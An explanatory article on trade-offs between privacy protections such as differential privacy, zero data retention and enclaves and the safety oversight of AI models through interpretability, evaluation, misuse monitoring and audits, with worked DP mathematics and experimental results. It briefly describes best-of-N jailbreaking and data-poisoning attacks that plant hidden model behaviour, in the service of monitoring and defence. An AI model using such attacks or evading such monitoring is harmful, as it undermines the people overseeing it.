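# When Privacy Protections and Safety Oversight of AI Systems Conflict

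## What privacy protections hide and what overseers need to see

AI systems take in personal data mainly in training, from text, images and records, many of which describe real people, and in use, when people enter medical questions, legal problems and company documents. Privacy protections are the technical methods and company policies that limit what anyone can learn about those people. Safety oversight is the work of checking why a model acts as it does, whether it can do dangerous things, and who is using it to cause harm. The two conflict when a protection hides information that a check requires.

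An overseer is anyone who checks an AI system for safety, such as its developer, a provider's monitoring team, an outside auditor or a regulator. The provider is the company that runs a model and serves it to customers. Often one company is developer, provider and overseer at once, and must then settle the conflict between privacy and oversight internally. Mengyi Xu, product counsel at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in March 2026 that weighing users' privacy against a product's safety was among the "hardest questions that we have to grapple with on a daily basis". Danielle Kehl, senior counsel at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described the two issues as "converging" in policy debates about young people. Whitford (2026) reported both remarks in *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety*. The two lawyers shared a panel that day, IAPP's *ChatGPT, Claude,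 North* (2026), at a Washington conference for privacy professionals.

### Four kinds of oversight

Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produced a given output. Its most common tool is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the result. Some attribution methods alter the input and observe how the output changes, which requires no access to the network's internals. Others do require that access because they compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, as Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) explain in *SoK*. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computation a network performs, needs the weights (the numbers that training sets) and the activations (the values the network computes for a particular input). Other research traces a behaviour back to the training examples behind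 it, which requires the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, recommends such tracing as a way for overseers to study how harmful behaviour emerges.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations need only black-box access, the ability to send queries and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out which techniques each level of access permits. Test sets and hand-written attacks require only queries. Gradient-based attacks, which search automatically for inputs that make a model fail, require access to the model's gradients, and an evaluator who wants to bring out a dormant capability by further training needs permission to change the model. Without the training data, an evaluator has trouble telling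 whether a model solved the test questions or had been trained on them.

Misuse monitoring means examining people's conversations with a deployed model to find harmful use, or harmful acts by agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. One conversation may be enough to expose a request for help with a weapon, but some attacks show up only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking" an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through, and any single variation may look like an isolated failure. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives this example, along with state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, as the reason for analysing many requests together. Totals are enough to answer some questions, such as whether a type of scam is becoming more common. The *International AI Safety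 Report 2026* (2026) credits monitoring with helping developers cut off malicious users, but warns that enforcement can hinder useful safety research and that some misuse is hard to detect.

An audit is a structured check of a system against stated criteria, often by an outsider. It can use all the techniques above and also examines the company itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, each requiring different access. At the lowest level, auditors have a few weeks of black-box access and a limited amount of non-public information, and they cannot detect intentional concealment. The second level adds subsets of the training data and samples of training and testing logs. At the third, auditors can examine the training data, detailed logs and the internals of all the models over several years. The more records auditors can open,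 the more confident they can be in their findings, and the more likely those records are to contain personal data.

### The main protections

Privacy protections act at different stages. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, places differential privacy and unlearning at the training stage and secure computation at inference, when a finished model answers requests.

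Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. The standard way to train a neural network under that limit, DP-SGD, caps each training example's contribution and adds noise. In federated learning, the data stay on participants' devices and only model updates travel to a central server. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, can let the server see the sum of those updates but no single one. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, for instance because a person has asked for deletion.

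Once a model is in service, the simplest protection is to store less data. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's commitment not to store prompts and responses after processing a request. Under a milder policy, the provider deletes the logs after a fixed period. A provider can also restrict its staff to usage statistics, which show how many conversations concern a topic without showing the conversations themselves. Redaction removes names and other personal details from text before anyone reads it, and a developer can apply it to the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer.

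The remaining protections come from cryptography and hardware. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is hardware that runs code on data that the machine's operator cannot read. In remote attestation, that hardware produces a signed proof of which code the enclave is running. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data and return an answer that the server cannot read. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could in principle use one to prove that its model reached a certain test score without revealing the model.

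### Differential privacy in numbers

Of these protections, differential privacy has the most exact definition, and much of the evidence about its effect on oversight turns on the size of one number. A computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, in the form that Cresswell (2025) gives in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, if

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

M is any computation that involves chance, such as training a model. D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, such as Anna's medical file, which only one of them contains. S is any set of possible outputs. The inequality must hold for every S and every such pair of datasets, in either order. A smaller ε, the privacy budget, gives a stronger guarantee. δ is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails, and practitioners keep it tiny, often between one in a hundred thousand and one in a million.

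When δ is zero and ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so an output with a 1% chance of appearing without Anna's file has at most a 2.7% chance with it. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,981. An output with a one-in-a-million chance without her file could then have a chance of up to 0.3% with it. For an output that starts at 1%, the factor sets no useful limit, because multiplying 1% by 2,981 gives more than 100%.

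ε also limits the success of a membership inference attack, in which an attacker sees the output and guesses whether Anna's file was in the data. If the attacker starts from even odds, the inequality caps the rate of correct guesses at e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest possible rate of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 4 | 55 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

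These are worst cases that allow for an attacker who already knows nearly all of the training data. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) cites work by Lowy and colleagues in which an ε of 7 or more still gave adequate protection against existing attacks. A large ε is therefore a weak guarantee, but a model trained with it may leak much less than the guarantee allows.

Ponomareva and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, call a differential privacy guarantee strong when ε is at most 1 and reasonable when it is at most 10. Above 10, they write, the guarantee is not sufficient evidence of anonymity on its own. These tiers assume that the guarantee covers all of a user's data, or that each user supplies only one example, because a guarantee for single records gives far less protection to someone with hundreds of records. Specialists disagree about the upper limit.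 Of the experts in *We Need a Standard* (2025), one said that "above 10 is basically no privacy" while another accepted values up to 20 for complex data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data, describes low values as not yet practical when the method involves training a large language model.

Under this definition, privacy loss accumulates. Two computations on the same data at ε = 1 can together have a privacy loss of ε = 2, so an overseer who keeps querying a protected dataset uses up a privacy budget that others may need. Analyzing an output later adds no privacy loss, so once a developer has trained a model with differential privacy, anyone may test it, examine its internals or compute explanations from it without weakening the guarantee, as long as they do not go back to the original data.

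### Private from whom

Data can be kept private from the public, other customers, the provider's staff or even the provider's software, so a claim of privacy needs to specify whom the data is hidden from. Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy*, distinguish central, local and distributed versions of differential privacy by who controls the raw data. In the central version, a trusted organisation holds the data and adds noise to what it releases to the public, but its own safety team can still read the original data. In the local version, each person adds noise before sending anything, so the safety team never receives the original data.

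Promises about the privacy of conversations are ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) tells eligible customers that the company does not retain their prompts and responses and that its personnel cannot review them. Automated safety systems still evaluate each interaction, so software processes text that staff cannot see. Under the policy Anthropic introduced in June 2026, a small group of approved reviewers could read conversations flagged for potential serious harm, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes the two companies' dispute that summer over whether a provider of the most capable models needs to keep such text at all.

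Many apparent conflicts between privacy and oversight become less serious once it is clear who must not see the data. For example, a hospital that wants no employee of the provider to read its prompts can still accept an automated filter. The conflict is harder to resolve if the hospital wants no readable text to reach the provider in any form, because that also rules out the filter and makes it difficult for the provider to monitor for misuse.

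### Personal privacy and commercial secrecy

Companies also withhold information for reasons that have little to do with personal data. Brundage and colleagues list model weights, proprietary training data, internal tools and detailed security documentation among the assets that law or custom often protects, and they name privacy law, trade-secret protection and export controls as separate grounds for restricting an auditor. These grounds are easy to confuse in argument. Casper and colleagues note that Google, while lobbying on the European Union's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated. Source code is rarely personal data, so users' privacy gives little reason to withhold it.

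Trade secrets and personal data need different remedies. A company can waive its own secrecy by signing a confidentiality agreement with an auditor and opening the files in a supervised room. It cannot sign away the rights of users and people in the training data, who are not parties to that agreement. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) describes the risk that attackers can sometimes recover training examples word for word by querying a model. A model's weights may therefore be both a trade secret and a store of personal data.

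### How a protection obstructs an overseer

A protection can get in an overseer's way by adding noise, by blocking access, by leaving no record or by removing evidence.

Differential privacy adds noise, so the overseer still gets an answer, but a less accurate one. Accuracy tends to suffer most where few people are involved. Gary Howarth of NIST, the US standards agency, explained in 2025 that small groups stand out more in data and may need more noise to protect them.

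Where a protection blocks access, the data exist but the overseer cannot open them. Secure aggregation blocks whoever runs the server, and homomorphic encryption blocks the provider. Blocking access can also help an overseer. A developer may refuse to give an outside evaluator its model weights, and the evaluator may not want the developer to see the test questions. If both put their material into an enclave, the test can run without either seeing the other's. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the organisation OpenMined, though only on small systems outside production.

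Under zero data retention, software can inspect a request as it passes, but an investigator who learns in May of an attack in April has no record of the requests to examine, whatever their legal powers. Unlearning and redaction remove existing evidence. Unlearning a set of documents may also erase the trace that would have explained a fault in the model, and redacting a name may hide from a monitor whom an agent was targeting.

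Judging how serious the obstruction is requires knowing what the overseer loses, whether anyone has measured the loss, and whether it follows from the privacy guarantee itself or only from one way of building it. The measurement is often inadequate. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* finds that benchmarks often assess privacy mechanisms in isolation, although real deployments combine training data, prompts, model updates and service infrastructure. Cresswell similarly criticizes research on trustworthy AI, which tends to improve one or two properties at a time and overlook the damage to others.

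Whether a loss of oversight is inherent can depend on what the overseer can access. Suppose an auditor wants to establish, from a finished model alone, whether a company trained it on a particular patient's file. If the company used differential privacy with ε = 1 and the auditor starts from even odds, no test can be right more than 73% of the time. The same limit applies to an attacker, because the definition of differential privacy doesn't distinguish between the two. But an auditor with permission to read the training set can look the file up.

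## Differentially private training and explanations of a model's behaviour

Most overseers never see the training set, so they work from the finished model. If it classifies a healthy scan as diseased, for example, they compute an explanation from the model to find out why. Differentially private training changes the model they examine. Since 2020, several research groups have measured how this affects explanations, mostly with small classifiers of images, text and sensor data.

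### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary neural-network training repeats one loop. A computer takes a batch of examples, calculates how to change each weight so as to reduce the error, and moves all the weights a small step in that direction. The list of desired changes is the gradient. Abadi and colleagues introduced DP-SGD in 2016 to keep any single example from moving the weights far. For a training set of N examples and an average batch size of B, each round has five steps:

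1. Draw a batch at random, giving every example the same probability q = B/N of inclusion.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖). A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by B.
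5. Move the weights according to this noisy average.

A program called a privacy accountant calculates the total ε from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of rounds. Developers usually choose ε first and then look for the σ that achieves it, as Saifullah, Mercier and colleagues did in *The privacy-explainability trade-off* (2024).

The noise can be large compared with what the model is meant to learn. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes private training of one part of a chest X-ray model, with 263,424 weights, C = 1.5, batches of 128 and a target of ε = 2. If σ were 1, the noise in the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.012 per weight, but across all the weights it would form a vector of length 6, four times the maximum length of the averaged gradient. Training still works because the noise points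 in a new random direction each round and partly cancels out, while the useful signal accumulates. Larger batches also help, since step 4 divides the noise by B.

Both clipping and noise could disturb later explanations of the model's behaviour. Unusual examples tend to have large gradients, so clipping shrinks their contribution most, and the model may never learn the feature that sets them apart. This is also one cause of unequal accuracy across groups. Noise that does not cancel out stays in the weights, and gradient-based attribution, which calculates backwards through those weights, can carry it into the score of every pixel. Perturbation methods cover a patch of the image and measure how the output changes. This averages over many pixels, so the noise should affect them less.

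### When an explanation uses up privacy budget

An explanation computed only from a model trained with differential privacy causes no further loss of privacy for the training data, a property known as post-processing. However, some explanation methods need more than the model.

LIME, a widely used method, approximates a complicated model with a simple linear one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, studied a general version that fits the linear model to a set of real records, often drawn from the training data. It looks for the vector φ that minimises

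L(φ) = (1/m) Σ α(‖x − z‖) · (φ·(x − z) − f(x))²

Here z is the case to explain, x runs over the m records, f(x) is the model's answer for each record, and α gives nearby records more weight. Each component of φ is the score of one feature. φ is computed from the records, so it can leak information about them. Patel and colleagues therefore add noise at every step of the fitting, much as DP-SGD does in training. On film reviews, at a strict ε of 0.1 per explanation, an average of 3.9 of the five words their method ranked most influential matched LIME's. But every explanation uses up more of the privacy budget. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the case that would have altered the decision, also get worse under privacy. Ferry and colleagues report that private versions require larger changes as the guarantee tightens.

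Tracing a behaviour back to training examples conflicts with differential privacy more directly. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) argues that "you cannot have it both ways", because tracing depends on inferences about the training data that private training is meant to prevent. Differential privacy by definition limits the effect of any single record, and that effect is what tracing tries to measure. An investigator looking for the single document behind a harmful output will find that no document had much influence. A large group of similar documents can still have a strong joint effect, so someone with access to the data can still trace a behaviour to a group.

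### Experiments on images and sensor data

Naidu, Priyanshu and colleagues (2021), in *When Differential Privacy Meets Interpretability*, trained image classifiers at values of ε from 0.5 to 10. They explained the classifiers' predictions with Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the regions that favoured a given class. To grade a map, they multiplied the image by it, so that mainly the highlighted regions remained, and measured how far the model's confidence fell. If a map highlights what the model relies on, the fall should be small. For photographs of cats and dogs, the average fall was about 2% without differential privacy, 5.8% at ε = 10, 11.7% at ε = 1 and 13.3% at ε = 0.5.

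The same researchers compared central and local differential privacy on retinal photographs from APTOS, a dataset for diagnosing diabetic eye disease. The central version used DP-SGD, and the local version added noise to the photographs themselves. The heat maps generally improved as ε rose in both settings, but AlexNet, the smaller of the two networks, was an exception at ε = 0.5 under local privacy.

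In a much larger study, first posted in 2022, Saifullah and colleagues trained 128 models with seven architectures on eleven datasets and applied nine attribution methods. Each combination of architecture and dataset had an ordinary version, a DP-SGD version, a federated version and a version with both protections. They simulated the federated setting by dividing each dataset into four or eight similar parts. The accuracies below are for the ResNet-50 architecture, with ε in brackets.

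| Task | Ordinary | DP-SGD | Federated | Federated with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes in a signal | 98.7% | 97.0% (5.0) | 98.6% | 97.4% (5.0) |
| Scanned documents | 90.5% | 72.6% (5.0) | 88.3% | 68.9% (8.8) |
| Skin lesions | 86.1% | 71.1% (4.7) | 82.2% | 70.9% (8.1) |
| Everyday objects | 87.3% | 59.0% (5.0) | 88.0% | 61.8% (35.9) |
| Synthetic shapes | 90.2% | 86.2% (4.6) | 92.2% | 85.1% (60.0) |

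DP-SGD made the attribution maps noisier in nearly every configuration, and the maps sometimes highlighted regions irrelevant to the task. The effect was worse for tasks that depend on fine detail, such as classifying skin lesions, than for tasks with coarse features. Perturbation methods produced less noisy maps than most gradient-based methods, as the mechanics of DP-SGD would suggest.

Federated training alone kept the maps close to those of the ordinary models and sometimes made them smoother, probably because averaging several models removes their individual quirks. Saifullah and colleagues also found that federated training reduced the noise from DP-SGD, and they recommend combining them when an application needs both privacy and explanations. The image results give only weak support for this advice, because the cleaner maps may partly reflect weaker privacy. On everyday objects, ε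 was 35.9 for the combination and 5.0 for DP-SGD alone, and on synthetic shapes it was 60 and 4.6. The signal-spike task is a fairer comparison because both versions had ε = 5, and the combination also removed some of the noise there.

Later results mostly point in the same direction. *Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (2026) reports that differential privacy harmed explainability even in decision trees, which people choose partly because they are easy to read. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) tested text classifiers with several methods that privatise the text itself. On a news-classification task, an evaluation score averaged over four explainers was 0.77 on unprotected text, 0.31 under one privacy setting and 0.83 under another.

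### Worse explanations or worse models

The private models in these experiments were usually less accurate as well, so an overseer needs to know whether the explanation has become unreliable or correctly describes a model that has learned less. A faithful explanation of a poor model is still useful because it shows the overseer not to trust the model, while an unfaithful explanation can hide a fault.

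Patel and colleagues found a clear case of the harmless kind. Their film-review classifiers reached 83.6% accuracy without privacy, 81% at ε = 10, 74% at ε = 2 and 52% at ε = 0.5, which is barely better than chance when there are only two possible answers. They also trained classifiers of facial expressions and explained how these classified one photograph, which all of them had wrongly labelled as happy. At ε = 0.5 the influential pixels were scattered at random over the face, while under weaker privacy the area around the lips began to matter. The researchers took the scatter as a sign that the model with the strictest privacy had classified the photograph at random, in which case the explanation was accurate.

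Whether a measure can separate the two possibilities depends on what it compares.

| Measure | What it compares | Does it separate a bad explanation from a bad model? |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the ordinary model's explanation | Explanations of two different models | No |
| Continuity | Neighbouring scores in one map | No, it measures only smoothness |
| Ground truth concordance | The map and the regions a designer marked as relevant | No, a faithful map of a model that uses the wrong cues scores badly |
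| Sensitivity | Maps of nearly identical inputs | Poorly, since an erratic model may need erratic maps |
| Average drop and area over the perturbation curve | The map and the same model's response to altered inputs | Partly |
| Infidelity | The change the map predicts and the change in the same model's output | Partly |

The first measure remains inconclusive even on inputs where the two models agree, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* compares explanations of chest X-ray classifiers only where the private and ordinary models make the same prediction, and describes the paired explanations as largely uncorrelated. Saifullah and colleagues raise this problem about their own study. They say that a dataset may contain several sets of cues that work equally well, and that separately trained models may rely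 on different ones.

The measures in the last two rows of the table come closer to a test because they check an explanation against the model that produced it. Infidelity is the average of (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² over random changes I to the input x, where f is the model's output and φ is the attribution map. It is small if the map correctly predicts how the output responds to these changes. To measure the area over the perturbation curve, a tester removes patches of the image in order of their scores, once from the most relevant and once from the least, and takes the difference between the two falls in confidence. These two measures give the best evidence that private training damages the explanations themselves. In Saifullah and colleagues' study, DP-SGD on its own almost always ranked last on the area over the perturbation curve and tended to rank last on infidelity, with more variation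 between architectures.

It is still weak evidence. The study mostly reports average ranks, which show that DP-SGD came last but not by how much. A less confident model's confidence also has less room to fall, so the model can score badly on the perturbation curve even if its map ranks every patch correctly. And an image with patches missing may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the model's response to it is a poor guide to how it handles normal images. There is also contrary evidence from *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025), which found that DP-SGD lowered accuracy but left the faithfulness of explanations about the same.

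A better experiment would compare each private model with an ordinary model of equal accuracy, perhaps one trained on less data, and would check each explanation only against the model it explains. Saifullah and colleagues tuned their private models to narrow the accuracy gap, but a gap of 28 percentage points remained on everyday objects. Until someone runs the matched comparison, the claim that differential privacy makes explanations less faithful is plausible but unproven.

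### Privately trained language models

VaultGemma, a language model with about one billion weights that Google trained entirely with DP-SGD and released openly, is the obvious subject for newer work. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The guarantee is weaker for a document that appears more than once, and the training mixture could include a document up to seven times. With about 518,000 sequences in each batch and σ at about 0.61, the noise vector was roughly 4% as long as the clipping limit C, compared with four times as long as C in the X-ray example.

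VaultGemma's developers tested it for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no exact or near copies, although every ordinary Gemma model produced some. Differentially private training also made the model less capable. It scored 11.2 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, against 39.8 for the similar-sized Gemma 3, and according to the report, its general usefulness was comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

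Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopaedia articles and checked their claims. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. When they fine-tuned another model, GPT-J, with DP-SGD, its predictions spread over more possible next words, and more so at ε = 8 than at ε = 16. Attribution methods for language models often score how much each input word raised the probability of the output, so flatter predictions could make these scores harder to interpret, though Ramesh and colleagues did not test this.

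Their experiment with invented facts is more informative for anyone who studies a model's internals. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on made-up statements, such as one naming the capital of a fictional country, and repeated some of them 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it failed to learn even those that appeared 900 times in total. An interpretability researcher may therefore find no trace of a fact in such a model because the model never learned it.

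Three common tools of mechanistic interpretability could test private language models more directly. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Circuit analysis traces which components of the model work together on a task. No published study appears to have applied any of these tools to a language model trained with DP-SGD, so the claim that private training makes them less reliable is untested.

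Related work offers only indirect evidence. Arnold, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2023), in *Disentangling the Linguistic Competence of Privacy-Preserving BERT*, probed a language model trained on text that had noise added to its words. The model's activations still captured properties of individual words but represented relationships between stretches of text poorly. Differentially private training adds noise to the gradients instead, which may damage the model differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) examined a version of GPT-2 with a deliberately disguised architecture. The attention heads, which move information between words, kept their roles, but the activations of individual neurons changed. If private training has a similar effect, findings about circuits of attention heads might still hold when findings about single neurons do not.

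VaultGemma makes a direct test feasible because Google trained it on the same data mixture as the Gemma 2 models and has released its weights.

### What explanations reveal about people

Explanations can also weaken privacy. In 2021, Shokri, Strobel and Zick studied whether an attacker could use attribution scores to tell if a given record had been in the training data. *Translating theory into practice* (Lucieri, Dengel and Ahmed, 2023) summarises their findings that the variance of the scores was sometimes enough for a good guess, and that gradient-based methods leaked more than perturbation methods. Models often fit their training examples more closely than new cases, and an explanation can expose the difference. Cresswell notes that the simple model LIME fits around a case varies depending on whether that case was in the training set.

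DP-SGD limits this leak. Saifullah and colleagues warn that an explanation is always a potential point of attack, however private the system. But when an explanation is computed from the model alone, the model's ε limits what it can reveal about the training records. A hospital could therefore publish such explanations from a privately trained model with a known limit on the risk to the patients in its training data.

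DP-SGD covers only the training data, so it does not protect the person whose case is being explained. Allana and colleagues examined an attack in which someone trains a second model to guess a sensitive attribute from the explanation. Duddu and Boutet had already shown that this attack can succeed even if the developer left the attribute out of the training data. Allana and colleagues tried synthetic training data, DP-SGD and noise in the explanations as defences, and reduced the risk of the attack by up to 49% while keeping accuracy and explanation quality. But Cresswell points out that adding noise to explanations gives the same case a different explanation each time, which makes it hard for overseers to treat any of them as the model's true reason.

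Restricting who receives explanations avoids that drawback. Saifullah and colleagues suggest that in critical applications only a small group of authorised users should get them. An auditor bound by confidentiality could then see exact attributions withheld from the public.

### Designs that aim for both

The easiest option is to use a perturbation method, since these methods leaked less in the membership attacks and produced less noisy maps under DP-SGD. However, a smoother map is not necessarily more faithful to the model, and Saifullah and colleagues found that private training often changed perturbation-based maps considerably as well.

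Harder, Bauer and Park built a model that needs no separate explainer in *Interpretable and Differentially Private Predictions* (2020). It combines a small number of linear functions, weighted according to the input. These functions show how each feature affected the answer, and because the model is small, DP-SGD adds noise to fewer weights. Using only locally linear functions also limits what the model can learn. Patel and colleagues object that the work doesn't bound how much usefulness is lost to privacy.

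In federated training, *Balancing Privacy Protection and Interpretability in Federated Learning* (2023) proposes an adaptive form of differential privacy intended to preserve gradient-based explanations. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) has participants share compact, differentially private summaries of their explanations, so that a model explains similar cases in similar ways at different hospitals or banks. The paper cautions that consistent explanations are not necessarily faithful.

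Patel and colleagues designed a way to make the privacy budget last longer when explanations draw on private records. If someone has already asked about a very similar case, the system returns the earlier explanation without using more of the budget. Otherwise it starts the new calculation from the most suitable earlier one, so it needs fewer noisy steps. In tests with 4,500 requests, the system used most of its budget on roughly the first hundred. Once the budget is gone, it can keep answering from past explanations alone, with larger errors. Widely scattered cases used more of the budget than similar ones, which is a drawback for auditors, who often want explanations of unusual cases.

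## Differential privacy and the rare cases auditors look for

Differential privacy limits how much each training record can influence a model. This does little to hinder the model from learning a pattern found in thousands of records, but it is a much greater hindrance when only one or two records contain the pattern. Auditors often look for such rare cases. They may want to know how a model handles a rare disease or a minority dialect, or whether someone has planted a hidden behaviour with a handful of documents.

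### Why rare cases can require memorisation

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives the main theoretical explanation for this loss of accuracy. Real data contain many small subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species from an unusual angle, and a training set contains only one example of some of them. That example may be an outlier that never recurs, or it may represent a kind of case that will appear again. A learning algorithm cannot distinguish the two from one example, so it has to memorise the outliers too in order to do well on the cases that recur.

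Feldman defines the memorisation of a record i as a difference between two probabilities:

mem(i) = Pr[correct on i after training with i] − Pr[correct on i after training without i]

In his numerical example, a training set has 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 possible subpopulations, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common). About 17% of the examples are each the only one from their subpopulation. An algorithm that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible algorithm, which is about 15% when there are ten classes.

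Differential privacy caps mem(i) at e^ε − 1 + δ, which is about 0.11 at ε = 0.1. Feldman also derives a sharper limit for a record whose label the other data do not help to predict. With ten equally likely labels, a private model labels such a record correctly with probability at most e^ε/10 + δ. This limit is 27% at ε = 1 and reaches 100% at about ε = 2.3. The definition therefore forces a loss of accuracy on one-of-a-kind records only when ε is small, and any loss at larger values comes from the training method.

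Under this theory, differential privacy reduces accuracy more for small groups. Feldman calculates that, at ε of about 1.8, a group with 50,000 examples loses 1.5 percentage points and an equally varied group with 10,000 loses 3.5. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that experiments on images and text have supported the theory, though it is unclear how well the mathematical results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

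### Accuracy gaps between groups

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured the effect in models trained with DP-SGD. In their most controlled experiment, they cut the number of 8s in a set of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500, left about 6,000 examples of each other digit, and trained a classifier on the result. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it recognised 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s. When they cut the number of 8s to 50, the private model could not learn the digit with ε below 10.

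They then tested the two parts of DP-SGD separately. Clipping without noise gave 93% accuracy on the 8s, and so did noise without clipping, so the damage came from combining the two. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, which produced large gradients because the model had not yet learned to recognize them. Clipping shrank those gradients to about the size of the noise, so the noise obscured them.

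A better training method could in principle eliminate this loss without weakening the privacy guarantee. At ε = 6.23, the guarantee allows one record to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 500, so it does not prevent a model from learning a digit from 500 examples.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar gaps in more realistic tasks. They trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, and differential privacy reduced its accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. A classifier that labeled tweets as positive or negative lost more accuracy on African-American English, which made up 1,000 of its 61,000 examples. Group size was not the only factor, since the private version of a species classifier still did well on reptiles, a fairly small class.

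An auditor who checks only overall accuracy can miss such losses. In the same study, private and ordinary language models predicted the next word in Reddit posts with about the same overall accuracy, around 18%. But the private models used a narrower vocabulary and did worse for users with moderately large vocabularies. Newer models show signs of a similar pattern. In Ramesh and colleagues' test of encyclopaedia articles, VaultGemma's best article on each science topic averaged 65% of claims correct, against 73% for Gemma 3. Its worst article on each topic averaged 15%, against 29% for Gemma 3. An auditor who looked at the worst articles would therefore see a much larger difference than one who looked at the best, though the two models differ in more than privacy, so the comparison is only suggestive.

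Cresswell attributes the gap between groups mainly to uneven clipping, which several remedies target. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) was an early attempt to equalise the loss across groups. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses a later method by Esipova and colleagues, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, which scales down nearly all gradients by a common factor so that unusual examples keep more of their relative weight. Larger batches also narrowed the gap in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, but increased ε.

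Some obvious remedies conflict with privacy. A developer cannot simply count each record from a small group several times, because DP-SGD's guarantee assumes a fixed limit on each record's influence. Feldman suggests using a weaker privacy setting for groups that would otherwise lose too much accuracy, if the gain justifies the risk, but people in those groups would then bear more of the privacy risk. Cresswell points to the same problem in fairness methods generally, because they increase small groups' influence on a model, which leads it to memorise their records and makes those records easier to extract.

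### What the guarantee says about several records

The definition of differential privacy compares datasets that differ by one record, but a small group or a poisoning attack involves several. The extension to k records is called group privacy. Suppose someone adds k records to a dataset D₀, one at a time, producing D₁, D₂ and so on up to Dₖ. Each dataset differs from the one before by a single record, so with δ = 0 the guarantee applies at every step:

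Pr[M(Dₖ) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Dₖ₋₁) in S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(Dₖ₋₂) in S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D₀) in S]

The k records together can therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). Suppose training on clean data produces a model with a certain bad behaviour 1% of the time, and an attacker adds ten poisoned records. At ε = 0.1, the factor is e^(10 × 0.1) = e, or about 2.7, so the probability can rise to at most about 2.7%. At ε = 8, the factor for even one record is about 3,000, which puts the limit above 100% and makes it useless.

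| ε | Highest probability after 1 added record | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 2.7% | No useful limit |
| 1 | 2.7% | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| 8 | No useful limit | No useful limit | No useful limit |

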